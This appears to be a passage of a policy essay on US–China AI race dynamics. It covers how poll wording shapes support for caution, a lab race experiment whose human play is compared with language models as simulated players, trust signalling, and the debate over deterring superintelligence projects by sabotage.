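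In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, published by TIME that year, 75 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible. A month earlier, Dupont and colleagues had found that a plurality favored speed. The table shows these results alongside those from the Gallup question, another question in the June 2024 poll, and a 2026 question that asked people to choose between quick development and safety review.

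| Poll | Cautious option | Racing option | Cautious (%) | Racing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Careful, controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | As fast as possible, to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75 in each party | not given |
| TIME, June 2024 | Use the US lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | As fast as possible, to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50 | 23 |
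| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if this means slowing down and letting countries like China lead | Develop AI rapidly, to have the world's most powerful systems | 35 | 43 |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if development is slower | As quickly as possible, even if this means fewer rules | 80 | 9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models for serious risks before release | No new review requirements; help US companies develop AI quickly | 69 | 19 |

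Support for caution runs from 35 to 80 percent, and much of the spread comes from what each option includes. In the poll where 75 percent chose caution, it meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists, and its only drawback was slower development. Dupont and colleagues gave caution a drawback, that China might lead, but gave none for speed. In the Gallup question, going faster meant giving up existing rules on both AI safety and data security, so someone who worries about identity theft but never thinks about superintelligence would have chosen the rules.

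The June 2024 question that produced a 50 to 23 split is stranger because its cautious option, using a country's lead to stop everyone else, requires the country to have a lead. A respondent who wanted the United States to win could easily have picked that option.

Mentioning China does not always turn people against caution. The 67 percent in the 2023 YouGov survey had been told of the risk of falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules in April 2026 even if this potentially ceded the lead to China. In a March 2025 survey by the same pollster, Change Research, a majority had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. The April 2026 question makes the loss sound less certain than the question Dupont and colleagues used, because it mentions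 "potentially" ceding the lead rather than "letting" China take it. Someone who weighs a loss by its probability, as the models do, has reason to answer the two questions differently. The polls were also two years apart, one of adults and the other of registered voters, which could explain the different results too.

Voters may also dislike both options. In its 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. These answers are consistent because most people rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. A pollster can therefore make the ban look popular or unpopular by choosing which alternative to offer.

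The two-state model cannot represent that first choice. The model by Armstrong and colleagues comes closer because its safety level can vary by degree. People who want both to win and to be careful may have an intermediate level of safety in mind, and asking them to choose between the extremes would not reveal it.

Leaving out a middle answer also affects responses to questions about speed. TIME mentions earlier polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 82 percent preferred slowing AI development and 8 percent preferred accelerating it. When Dupont and colleagues let respondents choose keeping about the current pace, about a third did, and only about a third wanted to slow down.

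### Sponsors with a cause

Organizations often pay for polls whose results they hope to use, and they can affect those results without falsifying anything by choosing the question, the alternative and the headline. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told 2,076 registered voters that China's latest models had caught up with American ones, then offered them three views. Forty-seven percent said China's progress threatened national security, 30 percent said China could overtake the American economy, and 23 percent were not concerned. Two of the three options expressed worry, and there was no option for people with mild or mixed feelings.

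The AI Policy Institute wants more caution and tends to find support for it. The report by Dupont and colleagues, which found a plurality for speed, has a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who argues that the United States must stay at the frontier. These views don't make either result false. The Special Competitive Studies Project is concerned with rivalry, but its survey with Gallup found overwhelming support for keeping the rules. A finding that does little to support its sponsor's position deserves somewhat more trust, although the wording of that question favored the rules.

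The AI Policy Institute defends its methods by pointing out that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. YouGov used identical wording, so the similar answers are good evidence that the institute's online panel was not unusual. They can't show that the wording was fair, because a slanted question would bias the answers from both panels.

### Separating wording from everything else

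All the comparisons above involve polls that differ in more than wording. The polls took place at different times between 2018 and 2026, some after large changes in what AI can do, and some sampled adults while others sampled voters. Only a split-ballot test can isolate the effect of wording. In this test, a pollster randomly divides one sample and gives each part a different version of the question at the same time, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

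None of the polls above reports a split-ballot test that compares ratings, agreement and forced choices on racing and caution, though one may exist elsewhere. The 2018 experiment varied what people read beforehand but kept the questions the same. The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples for several topics in 2026. It reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight framings, but these framings also describe different policies. Pew Research Center could run such a test, since its *Questionnaire* (2025) shows that its panel already has a setting that randomly assigns members to one of two forms.

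A pollster could divide 4,000 adults into four groups of 1,000. The first would rate the importance of leading in AI and of avoiding a catastrophe. The second would agree or disagree with statements about racing and slowing down, with half of the group seeing each statement reversed. The third would choose between the United States racing, described as raising the chance of catastrophe, and slowing down, described as raising the chance that China leads. The fourth would face the same choice with a middle option added, such as mandatory standards. With groups this large, a difference of more than about four and a half percentage points between two of them would be unlikely to be due to chance.

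The test would show how much the form of the question affects people's answers, but not which form is right, since that depends on the decision. A forced choice suits a vote on a moratorium, but a legislator drafting safety standards would learn more from the group offered the middle option.

### Confusion or a hedge

People who endorse both winning and caution might not have noticed that the two can conflict. Respondents to the survey by Dupont and colleagues agreed equally with opposing arguments, which fits this explanation. The 2018 researchers thought that warnings about an arms race would have to explain how investing in military AI makes cooperation less likely, which none of their short texts had done. They suggested trying op-eds or videos.

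But wanting both can also be sound strategy. In the two-state model's stag hunt, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks China is only 30 percent likely to hold back should want the United States to build, because restraint is the better choice only if that likelihood is at least 44 percent. She should also badly want an agreement, since mutual restraint is worth 0 to each country and mutual racing is worth −1.8 (in units of *W*). She would therefore tell a pollster both that the country should invest and that it should work hard to cooperate.

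Such a hedge can backfire if the rival sees the investment as a threat. Suppose that an agreement has a 50 percent chance if the United States does not prepare to race. If the talks then fail, the United States is left behind, which is worth −2.6, so not preparing is worth −1.3 on average. If it prepares and the talks fail, it gets −1.8. With these invented payoffs, preparing is the better course even if it makes an agreement less likely, as long as the chance of one stays above about 28 percent. Someone who wants both therefore needs a view on how China would respond to American investment, which the 2018 survey did not ask about.

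Some respondents weigh one danger against the other when they have to. Dupont and colleagues quote a Republican man who saw China as a threat but added, "I think we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok." In the model's terms, he was comparing *L* with the danger of a catastrophe. Another Republican man thought that other countries would accept no limits and would overtake the United States if it accepted them, which amounts to setting *b* at zero. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected this way of thinking altogether. She told the Associated Press that she did not understand why Americans could not be more humane than to say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it." Pollsters and reporters picked these quotations, so we can tell that some people reason in these ways but not how many do.

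Two short questions would separate confusion from hedging better than another rating scale would. Surveys could ask whether the United States should stop building superintelligence if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped, and whether it should stop even if China carried on.

| If China stops, the US should … | If China carries on, the US should … | Payoffs that fit these answers |
|---|---|---|
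| stop | build | Stag hunt |
| build | build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| build | stop | Chicken |
| stop | stop | Restraint is best whatever China does |

A person hedging in a stag hunt would answer "stop" and then "build." Someone who has never connected the two goals might give any of these pairs, and a different one a week later.

The closest evidence, which only partly addresses this question, is a 2018 Brookings Institution survey listed by GovAI. It found that Americans were divided over using AI in warfare, but that support rose if adversaries were developing it. This is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because people who become more willing to arm when an adversary does may still want to arm when it doesn't.

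## How people behave inside an experimental race

Poll respondents can say that the United States should both race and be careful without giving anything up. In an experiment, participants can win or lose money through their choices, and researchers can compare those choices with a formal model's predictions. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the AI race experiment described below, aims to test theorists' predictions this way and to help build more realistic models.

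People's choices when money is at stake can also differ from their stated opinions. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child, worth $60. A computer drew a random bonus. Parents whose price was higher than the bonus got the subscription, and the others got the money. Parents had a reason to answer honestly, because a false price could leave them with the option they wanted less.

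Parents offered over 60 percent more for AI when they imagined that 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used it than when they imagined that 20 percent did. The researchers told some parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20 percent worse on a test without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, but they offered about as much for it as the other parents did. But 57 percent of them preferred a world in which no student could use AI, compared with 44 percent of the others. Parents had no money at stake when they answered that question, so their answers may overstate the preference.

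The parents offered more for the subscription when more teenagers used AI. Bursztyn and colleagues liken their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game a player's best choice does not depend on what others do. A parent who would buy the subscription only if most others did faces something closer to a stag hunt.

### The race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of strangers play rival technology companies. They adapted the game from the theoretical model of Han and colleagues, in which precautions cost money and time. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points:

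| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns 1.4 points more whatever the opponent does. This matters much less than the prize of 100 points, worth £2, which goes to whoever is ahead at the end or is split if players tie. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

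Only the winner, or players who tie, can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. For a winner who always played Unsafe, the probability of a setback is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds faces half that probability. The loser keeps the points from each round, however often they played Unsafe.

Here is an invented race in the 60 percent version, which happens to end after six rounds:

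| Round | A plays | B plays | A's points | B's points | A's lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A wins by half a step. With the prize, A has 109.4 points, but A played Unsafe in half of the rounds and so has a 30 percent chance of losing all of those points. B keeps 7.6 points, worth about 15 pence. If B had played Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied, and B would have had a 70 percent chance of keeping 59 points. B's expected earnings would then have been about 41 points instead of 7.6.

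### What the rules reward

Suppose each player had to choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race. The formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han then give these average earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, players face no dilemma, because Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent does and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the race is a stag hunt. At 60 percent, a player should choose Safe only if they are at least 68 percent confident that the opponent will too. At 90 percent, about 3 percent confidence is enough. Players who had to commit in advance should therefore play Safe much more often in the 90 percent version.

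In the real game, players can choose again every round, which weakens the effect of the higher risk. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move has only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and the player earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. Under these rules, players do very badly if they take risks constantly but gain from an occasional risk that the opponent does not match.

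### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific. After some failed the comprehension test, ran out of time or dropped out, the main analysis covered 338 players and 2,888 choices from the second round onward. Nearly all of these players were presumably laypeople. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent were South African, so they differ from the Americans surveyed in most of the polls.

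The most reliable results are two failed predictions, which Fernández Domingos and Han had pre-registered (recorded before collecting the data). One prediction was that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both versions. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

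The other prediction was that people who like risk would play Unsafe more often. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. These picks did not predict how they played. One possible reason is that Safe is also a gamble, since a player who falls half a step behind loses the prize. Someone who dislikes risk therefore has no obviously cautious option.

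The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the early results. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than in the other two versions in a simple comparison. But the researchers ran the versions on different dates, and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and accounted for the links between partners' choices.

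The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. Such a search can turn up coincidences, so its results need confirmation in a new experiment. The table gives the main coefficients from their fullest analysis. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe became more likely, and the third column shows its effect on a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | New chance of Unsafe | Strength of the evidence |
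|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent just played Unsafe | 0.61 | 65% | Significant throughout the main analysis, weaker in the pre-registered one |
| The player opened with Unsafe | 0.22 | 55% | Not quite significant |
| The player is one step ahead, after both played Safe | −0.30 | 43% | Barely significant, and only if the analysis includes opening moves |
| The player just played Unsafe | −0.19 | 45% | Not significant, but larger and significant in the pre-registered analysis |

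The figures for the previous move assume that the other person had just played Safe and that the race was about level.

The strongest of these patterns is that players tend to follow their opponent's last move. In the pre-registered analysis, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But partners who copy each other become similar, so the adjustment may also remove some real copying.

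It is also uncertain who is influencing whom. If one player always chooses Unsafe and her opponent starts to imitate her, her later Unsafe moves will come after his even though she isn't reacting to him.

Fernández Domingos and Han named their paper after the effect of falling behind, but this effect is less robust. The coefficient of −0.30 applies only when both players have just played Safe. When a player has just played Unsafe and the opponent has just played Safe, the coefficients sum to +0.17, so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that treats all situations alike, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the association is not statistically significant.

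Falling behind may still make players take more risks. Unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to get ahead, which could hide this effect. The model of Roussel and colleagues predicts the effect in some races, but the experiment offers only suggestive evidence of it.

The fullest analysis leaves most of the variation from one move to the next unexplained. It scored 0.04 on a measure of fit where values between 0.2 and 0.4 count as excellent.

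### A model fitted to the results

Since players seemed to copy each other, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model like that of Han and colleagues. They kept its three strategies, which they call Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe. The last of these starts safe and then copies the other player. They also added Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts unsafe and then copies. Simulated players again tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earned more, and occasionally pick one at random.

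If the simulated players respond strongly to earnings, then at 10 percent risk the most common strategy is Always Unsafe, at 60 percent it is the one that opens with Unsafe and then copies, and at 90 percent it is Conditionally Safe. Nearly every move is Unsafe at 60 percent risk and Safe at 90 percent, which is very different from what people did.

To match the human results, the researchers made the simulated players respond much less to earnings and choose at random more often. With these settings, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more copies that person's strategy only 62 percent of the time. The model then reproduces the general pattern, with somewhat more Unsafe play in the 10 percent version than in the other two. This is weak support for the model, because it had only three median rates to match and the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data. The model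 also leaves out the effect of falling behind, except to the extent that copying represents it.

The risk in this game is unusual because a player can do better by deliberately coming second. This is why Conditionally Safe does well at 90 percent. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, it finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points in an average race, while the winner gets the prize but usually loses everything, and so averages about 12.

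### A risk that only the winner bears

A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would also harm a country that came second in the race. In the two-state model, both sides lose *D* no matter who built the system. In the experiment, a player's Unsafe moves endanger only that player's earnings, and only if they win or tie, so the game does not test whether people would hold back to prevent a shared catastrophe. The researchers chose this rule to isolate individual incentives, and they acknowledge that many real safety failures harm others.

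It is hard to guess how a shared risk would change players' behavior. A selfish player would have less reason for restraint, because part of the harm would fall on someone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies in this position, where each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the paper's illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months. One company's restraint achieves much less than the rule, because the others still gain as much from speeding up.

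People who care about their partner could react the opposite way and take fewer risks. They might also expect the partner to be more careful, since both could lose everything. An experimenter could test this by changing one rule so that a setback wipes out both players' earnings. Economists have used a similar rule in games about climate change, where group members may all lose their remaining money if the group misses a joint savings target.

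A bonus of a few pounds cannot reproduce the fear of extinction or the pressures of government, whatever rules the experiment uses. Simulation games with professionals come closer to how officials work, but give researchers less control over payoffs.

### Signals and trust

Players who copy each other can settle into restraint as easily as into racing, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they trust a player who cooperates first. Yoder and Haynes studied this in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, using a game that did not mention AI. They were testing a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who argued that two states with good intentions can always find a way to reassure each other.

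Some players had benign payoffs and others had hostile ones. Benign players faced the stag hunt introduced earlier. They earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. Hostile players faced the prisoner's dilemma, so they earned $1 for exploiting a cooperative partner. Everyone knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

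Each pair played two rounds. The second was played for the full amounts, and the first for between a fifth and twice as much. Kydd argued that the stakes in the first round affect whether players learn to trust each other. If the stakes are very low, a hostile player may cooperate to set up a more profitable betrayal later. If they are very high, even benign players are afraid to cooperate. At some level in between, only benign players cooperate, so their partners learn to trust them. Kydd argued that such a level exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

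The signals worked in the direction he predicted. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when first-round stakes were a fifth of the full amounts, and nearly 85 percent when they were double the full amounts. A cooperative move also increased partners' trust more when the stakes were higher. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round after moderate first-round stakes.

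However, they cooperated far less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favor cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every benign pair will cooperate in the second round. Even at the highest level of trust, at most 54 percent of benign pairs did. At the lowest level, between 20 and 40 percent did when the stakes were moderate, which counts against Kydd's claim that initial distrust need not matter.

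Some of this caution cost the players money. With two-thirds trust and a first round at 60 percent of the full amounts, a benign player could expect 91 cents from cooperating in the first round and 65 cents from defecting. Dislike of risk may explain part of the caution, but many of the players who defected were also too pessimistic. When cooperating was the better choice, benign players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. The defectors' trust also rose less after they saw a partner cooperate. In the two-state model, their *b* stayed too low even after evidence that should have raised it.

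Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers may be more rational than students and so behave more as the model predicts. But officials also face a harder problem, because the students knew the exact payoffs of each type and the odds of meeting one, while an American official has to guess both about China. If Kydd's logic carries over to AI, a small gesture such as sharing some safety research would prove little, since a government that intended to race could do the same.

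### Language models as substitutes for people

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as simulated participants. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the human players with seven models, each playing the race game against copies of itself. The researchers who ran the human experiment also worked on this comparison, which the team describes as exploratory.

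Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The AI models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but its choices depended much less on the opponent's last move. That move accounted for 48 percent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices and 7 percent in one that predicted GPT-5.4-nano's.

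People played Unsafe only about eight percentage points more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent than when it was 90 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. A researcher who tested the model instead of people would have concluded that players choose mostly based on risk.

The models also played in less varied ways. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, and the human players used all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two of the patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some of this difference is expected, because the study compared 340 different people with one model playing 60 times. But a researcher who replaced a panel of people with one model would get the same lack of variety.

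Giving a model different characters to play does not solve the problem. People's willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how they played, but models treated a description of their character's attitude to risk as an instruction. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

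A model can also choose a move without having followed the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and may have understood the game better. The human players, by contrast, had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

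The factors that predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices came closest to those that predicted people's choices, with the opponent's last move accounting for 51 percent of the weight. However, the model played Unsafe less than half as often as people did.

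## How people reason about threats and sabotage

Players in the race experiment could speed up or play safe, but they could not stop their opponent. States can try to stop a rival by hacking its computers, cutting the power to its data centers or bombing them. If both sides know this, each might hold back for fear of sabotage even though neither trusts the other.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

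In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that sees its rival nearing superintelligence will fear for its own survival and be able to sabotage the rival's project. The rival expects this and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They think states will behave roughly like this by default, and that governments should try to make the standoff more stable.

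In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads and China sabotages its AI development. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States backs down. They give a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

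The first step requires China to believe that one country could pull far ahead. Delaney and Peter Wildeford earlier doubted this because the two countries' AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a few months could be enough. Once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion, a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming one. Delaney accepts that this could happen, but says even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. He also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt has no reason to feel threatened, even if the doubt is mistaken.

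In the two-state model, this step amounts to making *L*, the loser's loss, very large. The closest evidence about laypeople is RAND's survey question on Chinese leadership in AI, but RAND did not ask whether respondents thought the United States would survive Chinese leadership.

### Whether sabotage would work

AI data centers are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes one in Indiana that draws an estimated 751 megawatts. On March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing outages across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates but did not attack it. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found the leading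 American data centers vulnerable to spying and cheap sabotage.

It is harder to know when to attack. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot see a rival's AI progress well enough for this kind of deterrence to work, and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry about the opposite mistake, in which a state acting on poor intelligence attacks a project nowhere near superintelligence.

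Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to reduce them by agreeing on inspections, telling each other what would provoke an attack, and starting with mild forms of sabotage. This is only a partial answer, because although a race may well tempt states to attack each other, a government that has prepared an attack and announced what would provoke it can also make a mistake more quickly. The reply also depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

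*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security could make things worse. If an AI project can withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten it only with missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects and want data centers built in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. Both positions follow from the logic of deterrence, but they might seem bizarre to the many Americans who told Gallup they wanted rules for AI safety and data security.

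### Whether the threat would hold anyone back

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage gives a state enough reason to stop its project. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or the project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

The two-state model shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 5 percent, so that building alone is worth 0.5 (in units of *W*) and holding back is worth 0. Let *h* be the chance that the rival's sabotage stops the project, and *F* any further loss the builder then suffers, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. Building is worth trying when

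0.5(1 − *h*) > *hF*.

If *F* is zero, the state should build unless sabotage is certain. But a small further loss can be enough to deter the state. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the state should hold back once *F* passes about 0.06. If sabotage works half the time, *F* has to pass 0.5, or half the value of winning.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state would continue its project if it expected a strong response, but they argue that the threat would be useful even if the state continued. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Continuing despite milder sabotage would also reveal its intentions. These effects would help, though less than preventing the project. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not halt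 it permanently.

In a stag hunt, sabotage can also give a state a way to respond to betrayal, so that it doesn't have to trust its rival. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, holding back while the rival builds is worth −2.6, and building alongside it is worth −1.8. Suppose a state that has held back can sabotage the rival without any loss to itself. If the sabotage works more than about 31 percent of the time, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the most favorable case for MAIM, and it depends on sabotage that doesn't start a war.

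Comparing an AI race with nuclear deterrence can be misleading. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how much a state would have to gain before it launched a nuclear first strike. Assuming the attacker loses almost nothing from the attack itself, a strike with an even chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal requires a gain at least as large as the harm from retaliation. If the chance is one in ten, the gain must be at least nine times that harm, and as the chance approaches zero, the required gain grows without limit. The same paper argues that the loser of an AI race has no similar protection, because the winner would dominate it completely and it could not strike back.

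Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM cannot work by retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, where the attack comes before the weapon exists. This answers the objection about retaliation but makes timing a more serious problem, because a state that relies on sabotage has to act on its best guess about someone else's research, while a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked.

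### When both sides sabotage each other

Deterrence succeeds if states threaten sabotage and seldom need to carry it out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. In this game's equilibrium, each country carries out sabotage against the other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

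Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and powerful new weapons that might come from AGI, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is unexpected, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal later. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. This agrees with the race models described earlier.

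In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who also writes for RAND, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. He wants to make states less afraid of losing. In the two-state model, a country that could withstand a rival's lead has a smaller *L*, so it needs less trust before it holds back.

Policy analysts in Washington already write about attacks on AI projects as options. Jacob Stokes, a former official, wrote a report for the Center for a New American Security on how the United States should prepare for AGI (CNAS, 2026). He suggests that a country behind in AI could sabotage the leading country's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. He also discusses missile strikes, which he calls the most dangerous option.

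TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* shows how one non-specialist reacted to the idea. The writer objects that if fear of the other side's AGI justifies bombing, China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers. He or she treats this symmetry as a reason to reject the proposal, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as the basis of deterrence. The writer also questions how anyone would verify that China had AGI, which is much the same as Arnold's objection. One journalist's reaction is not evidence of what the public thinks, and surveys have barely covered these questions.

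### Giving up control to make a threat believable

The best evidence on how non-experts judge such threats comes from *Delegating Destruction* (2026), in which Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a computer would carry it out.

This is based on an old idea in deterrence theory. Selten's chain store could not frighten its competitors because a price war would hurt the store too. If it had handed the decision to a machine that cut prices whenever a competitor appeared, even at a loss, the threat would have been believable. In a game of chicken, a driver can get the same effect by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

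The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, known as Dead Hand. Once activated, it would monitor Soviet soil for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A person still had to make the decision, and the theory predicts that a fully automatic system would be more frightening.

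Schwartz and Horowitz ran a vignette experiment. In this method, researchers write versions of a short scenario that differ in one respect and randomly assign each participant to read one of them.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version,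 the system is switched on.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, a measure of whether they believed the threat. They also said whether Britain should join NATO forces in crossing the line, which measured whether the threat deterred them.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. For the second survey, they removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, in case these had exaggerated the contrast. In October 2024, they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions in random order so the researchers could compare each MP's two answers.

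| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

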